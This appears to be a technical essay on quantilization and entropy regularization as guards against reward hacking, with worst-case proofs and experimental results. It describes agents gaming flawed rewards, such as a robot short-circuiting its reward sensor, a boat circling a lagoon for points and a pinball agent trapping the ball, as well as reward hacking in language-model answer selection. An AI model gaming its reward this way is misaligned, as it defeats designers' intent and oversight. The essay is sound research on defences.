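With $M = 0$ this is the earlier guarantee. Even a small $M$ lowers it sharply. If $M = 0.1$, the guarantee at $q = 0.1$ in the table drops from 1.25 to 0.35. Carey shows that quantilizing at a suitable $q$ still gives the best guarantee of any policy.

Now suppose that hidden reward can be arbitrarily large but never falls below $-L$. A maximizer is guaranteed at least its top score minus $L$, and an agent that imitates the demonstrations is guaranteed their average score minus $k$. Carey proves that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two. A quantilizer guarantees less because it never takes some of the demonstrated actions. An opponent can put a huge hidden gain on one of these skipped actions, which keeps the demonstrators' average acceptable, and a loss of $L$ on everything else.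 The quantilizer then suffers the same loss as the maximizer but has a lower score.

If hidden rewards have no upper or lower limit, only imitating the demonstrators has any guarantee. Suppose demonstrators take actions A and B half the time each, and an agent takes A 60% of the time. If A has a hidden reward of −1,000 and B has one of +1,000, the demonstrators break even, but the agent loses 200 on average. The opponent can make this loss arbitrarily large by scaling up both rewards.

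| Limits on hidden reward | Best policy in the worst case | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most $M$, no lower limit | Quantilize at the best $q$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[S] - k/q - (1-q)M/q$ |
| At least $-L$, no upper limit | Maximize or imitate | The larger of $\max_a S(a) - L$ and $\mathbb{E}_b[S] - k$ |
| None | Imitate | $\mathbb{E}_b[S] - k$ |

The bottom row seems the most realistic for an agent that acts freely in the world over a long time, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences, good or bad, that no score measures. MIRI lists as a known weakness that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. A quantilizer may keep or multiply the large expected harms in the base distribution while losing the large benefits that offset them.

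The top row is more plausible for a narrow task. A program that passes all its tests may be far worse than its score suggests, but it is unlikely to be far better. Quantilization is useful in such a case only if everything important appears in either the score or the demonstrations, and doing somewhat better than the demonstrators is enough. The middle row suits a system whose mistakes have limited consequences, such as one that writes drafts for a person to check. The designer may as well maximize in that case, provided the checker catches the exploits.

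### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified games with deliberately flawed scores. In Mountain Car, a car must get out of a valley to reach a finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must move forward. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, players can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey assumed that the designer disapproves of this trick.

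| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy objective | True objective | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Keep going and cover distance | Much better at $q = 0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for the bumper trick | Somewhat worse |

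The imitator was a neural network that Carey trained to copy the demonstrators' moves. Each quantilizer was a similar network that copied only the top fraction $q$ of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy score. Carey reported results for $q$ of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. He compared the quantilizers with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

All three maximizers found exploits. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximizer in every game. But the imitator beat the maximizer too, and in two of the three games it beat the quantilizers, so most of the quantilizers' safety seems to have come from copying people.

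The results also don't match the theory very well. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the penalty there can never raise the score, but quantilizers did best in Hopper. One likely reason is a shortage of data. At $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer had about 38 demonstrations to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as $q$ fell, which suggests the networks weren't reproducing the better games they were meant to copy.

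The success in Hopper isn't good evidence for randomizing either. Carey's program took the average of the movements that the network predicted for each joint instead of drawing one at random, so the robot's behavior in any given position was deterministic. The gain came from copying better demonstrations.

### Guarantees without demonstrations

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on human behavior. Their proof instead assumes a limit on the number of places where the reward is wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

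In their model, an agent moves among $N$ states. It observes each state's true reward, which is between 0 and 1, except in at most $m$ corrupt states. They measure the agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns per step in the long run than an agent that knows the true rewards.

Without some restriction on corruption, every possible world has a counterpart in which the agent observes the same rewards but the true rewards are reversed, and no agent can tell the two apart. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that $m$ is limited. They also assume conditions that favor the agent. It can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also common: for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

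Even under these conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1, the worst possible. The same is true of an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes its best estimate of the true reward. It can't tell which states are corrupt, so the one it chooses may be corrupt. Correcting the observed rewards, the usual remedy for ordinary noise, therefore has no good worst-case guarantee here.

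The quantilizing agent in the paper visits every state, draws one uniformly from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. By assumption, this acceptable set contains at least $(1-\delta)N$ states. In the worst case, all $m$ corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is then at least

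$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

This is largest when $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1-\sqrt{m/N}\right)^2.$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent should accept observed rewards above about 0.97, and its regret is at most 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

Everitt and colleagues agree that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. They compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a method that is usually fast but very slow on certain lists. Shuffling ensures that no particular list is reliably slow. They argue that a maximizer needs similar protection because the states it prefers are often the corrupt ones.

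The outcome also depends on what the agent randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state worth 0.99, and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that often picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that draws evenly between the two states will end up there half the time. Drawing among high-scoring policies has the same problem, since many of them may get their reward from a single corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give a more general agent that draws among policies with different sources of reward, but they call it impractical because it must evaluate every fixed policy.

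They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. Most other tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with a "softmax" version that picks actions at random but favors those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The bottom row gives the calculated reward for choosing among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

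| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even draw, calculated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goals, the quantilizing agents did about as well as an even draw should and far better than the alternatives. But their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, because an agent that draws one tile and stays there does either well or very badly. With one goal, the agent that used the recommended threshold of 0.8 did only slightly better than softmax. The grid doesn't meet the theorem's condition that good states are common, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it.

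Everitt and colleagues consider a less artificial case, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished a race. Circling earned only about 20% more points than winning. They speculate that a quantilizing agent could give up that 20% and choose from a wide range of winning policies. The reward a quantilizer must give up depends on the size of this gap, which designers usually don't know in advance.

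### Is the guarantee worth the price?

These experiments are small and use learning systems that are now old. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind's prediction that weaker optimization would reduce performance too much supports this view.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects more specifically to using a generative model, such as a language model, as the base distribution, because quantilizing adds little selection pressure for the risk it allows. A 0.1-quantilizer selects from the best tenth of the model's outputs, which is about 3.3 bits of selection, but its expected harm can be up to ten times that of the base distribution. Each further bit doubles this limit. The post concludes that developers would probably gain more from training a bigger model for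 longer. This is a strong argument against quantilizing to make systems more capable, but it applies less to a developer who already plans to select outputs by score and wants to limit the damage.

The closest recent experiments involve language models that generate several answers and pick one by score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for several such selection rules, there can be a threshold beyond which selecting more strongly for high scores lowers the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares softened selection rules with a pessimistic rule that lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. In that experiment, the pessimistic rule resisted reward hacking better, and combining it with softened selection gave about the same stability as using it alone.

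## Which reward errors does an entropy bonus guard against?

An entropy bonus guards against modest errors in the reward, provided that overestimates of some actions come with underestimates of others. It gives little protection against a single action whose score is far too high unless the temperature is about as large as the error, and at that temperature the agent mostly ignores the score.

### From the bonus to a policy

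In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, an agent maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t))\right],$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ is the temperature. For a single decision with proxy score $S(a)$, the objective is $\sum_a \pi(a)S(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$, and the best policy is the *softmax*:

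$$\pi_\alpha(a) = \frac{e^{S(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a e^{S(a)/\alpha}.$$

To see why, rearrange the formula to get $S(a) = \alpha\log Z + \alpha\log\pi_\alpha(a)$ and substitute this into the objective, which becomes

$$\alpha \log Z - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\alpha$, so no other policy does as well as $\pi_\alpha$.

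A softmax policy depends only on the differences between actions' scores. An action that scores $\alpha$ more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores $10\alpha$ more is about 22,000 times as likely. The same formula holds over many steps if $S(a)$ is the action's long-run value. That value includes later entropy bonuses as well as later rewards, so the agent also favors actions that lead to higher entropy in the future.

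As in the toy case, entropy and KL divergence from the base distribution $b$ add up to $\log n$ when $b$ is uniform over $n$ actions. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty for deviating from the uniform distribution, plus a constant $\alpha\log n$. With any other base distribution, the same penalty makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $b(a)\,e^{S(a)/\alpha}$. The uniform distribution itself depends on how the designers list the actions.

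### An imaginary adversary

The link between entropy and worst cases is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid describe it in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) as a game between a decision maker and Nature. The decision maker assigns a probability to each possible outcome and loses the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. With $n$ outcomes and no other information, a uniform forecast always loses $\log n$. Any other forecast gives some outcome a probability below $1/n$, so it risks losing more. The uniform forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case loss, and it also has the most entropy. Grünwald and Dawid extend this result to much more general problems.

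In the reinforcement learning version, an imaginary adversary changes the rewards. Let $c(a)$ be the amount that the adversary cuts from the score of action $a$, with a negative value for a raise. As Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, a KL penalty with temperature $\alpha$ corresponds to the budget

$$\sum_a b(a)\,e^{c(a)/\alpha} \le 1.$$

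Because the exponential grows so fast, one large reward cut uses far more of the budget than many small ones. Raising rewards frees up budget that the adversary can use for cuts elsewhere.

The proof is short. For any cuts within the budget,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)c(a) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,b) = \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{b(a)e^{c(a)/\alpha}}{\pi(a)} \le \alpha\log\sum_a b(a)e^{c(a)/\alpha} \le 0.$$

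The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore cost the agent at most $\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,b)$ on average. It reaches this maximum by cutting $c(a) = \alpha\log\left(\pi(a)/b(a)\right)$, which uses up the budget exactly because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. So

$$\min_{c}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\left(S(a)-c(a)\right) = \sum_a \pi(a)S(a) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,b).$$

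The left-hand side is the agent's expected reward in the worst case and the right-hand side is its penalized objective, so an agent that maximizes one also maximizes the other. This is an example of *convex duality*, and here it assumes an adversary that sees the policy but not the action drawn from it.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with two actions, or "arms", with rewards of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 with a uniform base distribution, the softmax policy takes the better arm with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. The adversary does the most damage by cutting the better arm's reward by $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and raising the other's by 0.62. The agent then gets 1.62 whichever arm it draws.

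No other policy guarantees as much. If the agent always took the better arm, the adversary could cut that arm's reward by almost $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, leaving about 1.31, and offset the cut by hugely raising the reward of the arm the agent never takes. Choosing between the arms with a fair coin guarantees 1.5, since no change within the budget can lower the average of the two rewards.

### Why the exploit falls outside the budget

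Each term in the budget is positive, so no single term can exceed 1. This limits the cut on any one action:

$$c(a) < \alpha\,\log\frac{1}{b(a)}.$$

With 1,000 equally likely plans and a temperature of 1, the limit is about 6.9. The exploit in the running example does 1,000 units of harm, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The adversary can cut one plan's reward by close to 6.9 only by raising the rewards of the other 999 plans enormously. If those plans' scores are exactly right, they use 0.999 of the budget, and the remaining 0.001 allows no cut to the last plan. A milder exploit might score 5 but be worth nothing, while the other plans score 0. The budget covers this error only if each of the other plans is worth at least 0.16 more than its score. In general, the cuts must average zero or less under the base distribution, counting increases as negative cuts, so the budget never covers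 a proxy that overestimates some actions and is accurate about the rest.

A guarantee can still hold for such a proxy at a lower level. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the adversary an extra allowance $\varepsilon$, so that the budget becomes

$$\alpha\log\sum_a b(a)\,e^{c(a)/\alpha} \le \varepsilon,$$

and the agent's guaranteed reward falls by $\varepsilon$. To cover the exploit in the running example, $\varepsilon$ must be 993 at temperature 1, 314 at temperature 100 and only 1.7 at temperature 1,000. The last of these is real protection, but at that temperature an extra 10 points of score make a plan only 1% more likely.

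A quantilizer's protection doesn't depend on how high the exploit scores. In the following comparison, the 999 harmless plans all score 0, the exploit does 1,000 units of harm, and the quantilizer draws from the top tenth.

| Exploit's score, in multiples of the temperature | Softmax chance of the exploit | Softmax expected harm | Quantilizer expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 2.7 | 10 |
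| 3 | 0.020 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 129 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 957 | 10 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

The softmax policy is the safer of the two when the exploit barely outscores the other plans, but it gives almost no protection when the exploit's lead is large.

Limiting scores to between 0 and $R$ would help, because a softmax policy could then make no action more than $e^{R/\alpha}$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Setting $\alpha = R/\log 10 \approx 0.43R$ gives the same cap of 10 as a 0.1-quantilizer, so the quantilizer's bound on expected harm also applies to the softmax policy. A reward for a single decision is easy to cap, but over many steps the total reward can vary far more than the reward at any one step.

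### Starting from the errors

Brekelmans and colleagues start with a penalty and work out which reward errors it covers. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a recipe for doing this with any convex penalty on the policy. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, derive the penalty from the errors. A designer states which reward errors are possible, and the penalty is the largest expected loss those errors could cause the policy.

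Their approach makes it easier to compare an entropy bonus with a quantilizer. Suppose a designer believes only that the proxy's overestimates average at most $k$ under the base distribution, with no limit on how large any one of them is. An adversary would put the whole error on the action with the highest density ratio, so the expected loss is at most

$$k\,\max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}.$$

An agent that maximizes its expected score minus this penalty is a quantilizer, because no other policy gets a higher expected score under the same cap on the density ratio.

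An entropy bonus and a quantilizer therefore suit different beliefs about the proxy. The quantilizer's budget limits the plain average of the errors, while the entropy bonus limits their exponential average. An error of 1,000 on one plan in 1,000 has the same plain average as an error of 1 on every plan, but at temperature 1 the first requires an allowance of 993 and the second an allowance of 1. A designer who worries about rare but enormous errors should prefer the quantilizer's budget, because an entropy bonus in effect assumes that such errors don't occur.

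### Does a higher temperature give more protection?

Eysenbach and Levine extended the adversarial argument to decisions over many steps. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. At temperature 1, it equates $J(\pi)$ with the worst expected total reward over a robust set of alternative reward functions $\tilde r$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \log\sum_a \exp\left(r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

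For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. The two sides are equal when $\varepsilon$ is zero, and a positive $\varepsilon$ lowers the worst case by $\varepsilon$. The limit applies to an average over the states the agent visits, so the adversary can make larger changes in some states than in others. The proof turns the limit into a penalty and uses the same duality between entropy and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

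This budget leaves out the base probabilities, which is the point on which Brekelmans and colleagues disagree with them. When Eysenbach and Levine analyze temperature, they require

$$\sum_a e^{c(a)/\alpha} \le 1.$$

Every term must then be below 1 whenever there are at least two actions, so every $c(a)$ must be negative, which means the adversary can only raise rewards. In the two-armed case, its most damaging move leaves both arms worth 2.31, more than either was originally worth. As Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge, this robust set doesn't contain the original reward function. It also contains no case in which the proxy overestimates an action.

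The robust set also shrinks as the temperature rises. If the adversary changes both arms by the same amount, it has to add at least 0.69 at temperature 1 and at least 1.39 at temperature 2. More entropy therefore appears to make the agent less robust, which Eysenbach and Levine call somewhat surprising. Elsewhere in the same paper, they recommend a higher temperature for protection against changes in the environment.

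Brekelmans and colleagues resolve the puzzle by weighting each term by its base probability, as in the budget used above. For $n$ equally likely actions, this lowers the objective by the constant $\alpha\log n$. The agent's behavior is exactly the same, but the guarantee is different. The robust set now includes the original rewards and some cuts, and it grows with the temperature. In the two-armed case:

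| Temperature | Chance of the better arm | Upper limit on the cut to one arm | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 3.47 | 1.52 |

Their version is more useful to a designer worried about exploits because it allows for overestimates. Without the correction, a designer might mistake the objective's value in the two-armed case, 2.31, for an achievable reward, although neither arm yields that much. With 1,000 actions, the overstatement would be 6.9 at temperature 1.

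Brekelmans and colleagues also plotted the worst-case reward changes in a small grid world, where an agent gains 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving up or down toward the water. It always lowers the reward for actions that the agent favors relative to the base distribution and raises the reward for actions that the agent avoids. The guarantee depends on both kinds of change. Real exploits resemble the reductions, since a capable agent favors exploits, but designers have less reason to expect the increases.

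### Training on the wrong reward

Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. They compared an agent with an entropy bonus to a standard agent and to fictitious play, which trains against an adversarial reward. The standard and entropy agents both did well on the original reward, but only the entropy agent did well on the worst-case reward, $r - \log\pi$.

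This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test scored every agent on nearly the same objective that the entropy agent had trained on. The average of $-\log\pi$ under the policy is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case score is reward plus entropy with a temperature of 1. The entropy agent had trained on the same sum with a temperature of 0.2. The test confirms that the algorithm optimizes its intended objective, but it doesn't show how the agent would cope with a reward error that a designer might plausibly make.

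Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, came closer to that situation by training agents on one reward and testing them on another. They used soft actor-critic, a common algorithm with an entropy bonus, on two simulated tasks. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, they added about 5 points to every true reward of −5 or lower, which made poor positions look much better than they were. In HalfCheetah, where the agent controls a running robot, they added about 3 points to every reward of zero or less. They then measured the average true reward over 1,000 episodes.

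In both tasks, agents with some entropy bonus earned more true reward than agents with none, but an entropy weight of 1 in Pendulum or 2.5 in HalfCheetah was too high and hurt performance. These results fit the idea that moderate randomness helps when the reward is wrong, but Husain and colleagues describe them as brief illustrations.

The adversarial theory doesn't explain the improvement well. The added points were almost all overestimates, and errors of that kind fall outside the budget unless the guarantee drops. In Pendulum, the upright position still earned the highest reward, so an agent that perfectly maximized the altered reward would have done what the designers wanted. The bonus may have helped by making the agent explore instead of settling for the easy points. An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the randomness after training and including an exploit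 that outscores the intended behavior.

Designers who can list the rewards they might have meant can use Eysenbach and Levine's method to search for a single training reward whose robust set contains every reward on the list. An agent trained on that reward with an entropy bonus has a guarantee for all of them. Eysenbach and Levine tested the method on ten random problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards, and scored each policy by its worst result across the five candidates, relative to the best possible.

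| Method | Worst-case reward, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus with the searched-for reward | 0.91 |
| Uniform random choice | 0.60 |
| Maximizing the lowest candidate reward for each action | 0.56 |

The method works here only if the designers deliberately make the reward pessimistic, and an entropy bonus on an ordinary proxy lacks that advantage. The designers must also foresee the alternatives, so an exploit that nobody thought of could still fall outside the robust set.

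### Changes in the environment

Much of the evidence that entropy bonuses make agents robust concerns changes in the environment. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents with and without an entropy bonus to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then placed an obstacle in the way. The standard agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy agent had learned many routes and often got around it. In another task, the agents had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, but only the entropy agent still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimeters.

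The benefit depended on the temperature, which is the weight on the entropy bonus. When Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck aside partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest weight coped with the larger disturbances. In a navigation task, adding random noise to the standard agent's movements got it around a new obstacle but also pushed it into penalized areas. The entropy agent had learned to move precisely when it was close to those areas and more randomly where it had room.

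These experiments show that knowing several ways to do a task helps when one of them stops working. They don't show that the agent would avoid an exploit. If an exploit scores well, the agent may learn several ways to reach it instead.

The theory for changed environments is weaker too. Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on performance, and the bound requires training the agent on a different, pessimistic reward that includes the logarithm of the original. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the original environment can exactly match the worst case over a set of changed environments. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tests agents with noisy observations, says the reasons for their robustness are not yet well understood.

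### Errors that span many states

Random decisions can still lead to the same place, as in the earlier example of 99 actions that all led to one corrupt state. Ashlag and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus usually spreads an agent's behavior around one main path, so a large obstacle on that path can still stop it. They compare this with a *state entropy* bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its time across many states. In their version of the pushing task, agents with the state entropy bonus often got past an obstacle that stopped agents with an ordinary entropy bonus. The disagreement with Eysenbach and Levine's result is partly a matter of degree, because small variations in route help less when the obstacle is larger.

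Ashlag and colleagues show that an ordinary entropy bonus guards against an adversary that responds only to the policy's action probabilities in each state. A state entropy bonus guards against one that also responds to how often the agent visits each state, and so can target the places where the agent spends most of its time. Exploits are often found in such places, like the lagoon in the boat race. State entropy therefore seems better suited to this problem, although its benefits depend more on having enough trial runs to estimate where the agent goes.

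Reward errors may also share a cause, such as a faulty sensor or a careless grader, which tends to produce the same mistake in many states. Standard robust methods often treat the errors in each state as separate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links the adversary's changes across states by requiring the alternative rewards to stay correlated with the proxy. This replaces the entropy bonus's general-purpose budget with an assumption about how the proxy relates to what designers want. Designers may be able to check that assumption on ordinary behavior.

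Some tasks leave little room for the randomness that an entropy bonus encourages. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studied control problems that require precise actions and found that the bonus can steer learning away from a working policy. In these tasks, a temperature high enough to guard against a serious reward error could stop the agent from doing the job at all.

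## From which distribution should the agent draw?

Choosing "at random" is undefined without a distribution to draw from. A draw that is even over one list of actions can be uneven over another list of the same actions. The distribution also determines much of what the agent can achieve and the harm it might do. Human behavior is the most promising source, but designers often have only an imitation of it, and an agent can exploit the imitation's mistakes.

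### Two options or ten?

Suppose an agent can deliver a package by van or by drone, and both are equally good. Its software lists the van once and the drone nine times, with a separate entry for each flight altitude. A uniform draw from the ten entries picks the drone 90% of the time, although most people would count only two options.

An entropy bonus also favors the drone. Giving the van half the probability and splitting the rest evenly among the nine drone entries yields an entropy of $\log 6 \approx 1.79$, while a uniform draw from all ten entries yields $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. In a softmax policy with temperature $\alpha$, listing an action $n$ times has the same effect as adding $\alpha\log n$ to its score. At a temperature of 1, listing the drone nine times effectively adds about 2.2 points to its score.

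Extra entries can also undo a quantilizer's protection. In the running toy case, a draw from the top tenth of 1,000 plans picks the exploit 1% of the time. If the list instead contains 111 wordings of the exploit and the same 999 harmless plans, the top tenth consists entirely of exploits, so the quantilizer always picks one. It still stays within its cap, because a uniform draw from the whole list would now pick the exploit 10% of the time, and the cap allows ten times that.

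Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewarding an agent for the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of its actions. If each action has a predictable result, their method replaces the usual bonus for an action, $-\log\pi(a|s)$, with

$$-\log\left(\pi(a|s)+\eta(s,a)\right),$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ is the total probability of all the other actions that lead to the same next state. This is equivalent to merging duplicate actions into one. The agent finds the duplicates by learning to guess which action took it from one state to the next. If several actions could explain the same move, it treats them as redundant.

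They tested the method in a grid of four rooms, with the agent starting in the bottom right corner and the goal in the top left. The agent could move in four directions, but its list of actions included many copies of "right". With 35 copies, a uniform policy moves right 92% of the time. As the number of copies grew, a standard entropy-bonus agent stopped reaching the goal, while the modified agent still reached it. On simulated robots, the modification helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. These experiments tested exploration rather than resistance to exploits, but a hedge that relies on the same bonus also depends on how the actions are listed.

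Merging duplicate plans requires deciding which differences matter. Two plans that differ only in the name of a log file lead to different states, so a program that merged only identical results would count them separately. A designer who tells the program to ignore file names is judging what is important, and that judgment may be incomplete in the same way the original objective was.

### Speeds and travel times

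For continuous actions, the usual formula replaces the sum in the definition of entropy with an integral. The result, called *differential entropy*, depends on the units. A uniform choice of steering angle over a quarter turn has an entropy of 4.50 in degrees, 0.45 in radians and −1.39 in full turns. *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying two coordinates by $a$ and $b$ adds $\log|ab|$ to the entropy.

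A change of units adds the same constant to every policy's entropy, so it doesn't change which policy is best at a given temperature. The change can still matter because some algorithms adjust the temperature to reach a target entropy, and a target chosen for degrees would be far too high for radians. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an adjustment rule of this kind, which raises the temperature whenever entropy is below the target.

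A change of coordinates is more serious when it stretches some parts of the range more than others. Suppose a self-driving truck must cover 60 kilometers at a constant speed between 20 and 60 km/h, so the trip takes between one and three hours. If it picks its speed uniformly, it has a 75% chance of driving faster than 30 km/h. If it picks its travel time uniformly, the chance is only 50%. Both distributions maximize entropy, the first over speed and the second over travel time.

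*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) works out a case from robot control. The program draws a number $u$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with $a = (\tanh u + 1)/2$. The entropies before and after the squeeze are related by

$$H(a) = H(u) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left|\frac{da}{du}\right|\right].$$

A bonus for $H(u)$ can make behavior more extreme. It always pushes $\sigma$ upward and does not directly affect $\mu$. If nothing in the reward opposes it, $\sigma$ grows until almost every action lands near 0 or 1, so a motor would nearly always be fully off or fully on. A bonus for $H(a)$ instead pulls the average action toward the middle and pushes $\sigma$ back down once actions pile up at the two ends.

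Density ratios avoid this problem. A change of coordinates multiplies the policy's density and the base distribution's density by the same factor, so $\pi(a)/b(a)$ stays the same, as does the KL divergence. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) notes that entropy measured relative to a prior distribution does not change under a change of variables, for both discrete and continuous quantities. But somebody must still choose the base distribution, and a uniform distribution over speeds is different from a uniform distribution over travel times.

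### Is a uniform draw safe?

An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution, so a designer who adds one is implicitly choosing that base. At a high temperature, the agent's actions are close to uniformly random, which is safe only if typical actions are safe.

Typical actions are safe for many machines, mainly because they achieve nothing, as when an untrained robot just falls over. But this safety comes from the machine's surroundings, not from the randomness. Random settings could ruin a chemical plant, and random movements are dangerous in a robot that holds a scalpel.

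A uniform base is also too weak to be useful. Suppose an agent types 30 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about $10^{43}$ possible strings, so a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about $10^{-43}$ to find one particular command. The $1/q$ bound would then give no protection, because it would allow $10^{43}$ times the base distribution's expected harm.

A designer could instead draw uniformly from the acceptable set. This removes the useless plans, but the result depends on how many of the acceptable plans are exploits and on how the designer counts plans. Suppose a robot with ten possible movements can finish a task in five steps and then either stop or make five more movements. One plan stops and 100,000 continue, so a uniform draw will almost always add five pointless movements. These may be harmless in an empty room, but the draw gives no extra weight to plans that do only what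 the task requires.

### Three bits of choice

In a 2021 LessWrong post, itaibn0 argued that a $q$-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, an optimizer whose output is at most $\log_2(1/q)$ bits long. That is about 3.3 bits at $q = 0.1$ and 10 bits at $q = 0.001$. The equivalence is approximate and ignores a constant number of extra bits.

One half of the argument starts with a long list of strategies that a fixed program generates by sampling from the base distribution. On average, one in every $1/q$ strategies on the list is in the top fraction $q$. An optimizer can therefore match a typical quantilizer by searching the list for a good strategy and outputting its position, which takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The other half relies on a base distribution that favors strategies with short descriptions. A strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe then has a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$,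 so a quantilizer with a $q$ of about $2^{-n}$ does at least as well as the best $n$-bit strategy.

The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because AI safety researchers had already considered limiting the number of bits an AI system can output and found it unsatisfactory. A system limited to 10 bits can do very little, while one allowed 1,000 bits can describe a program that does something dangerous.

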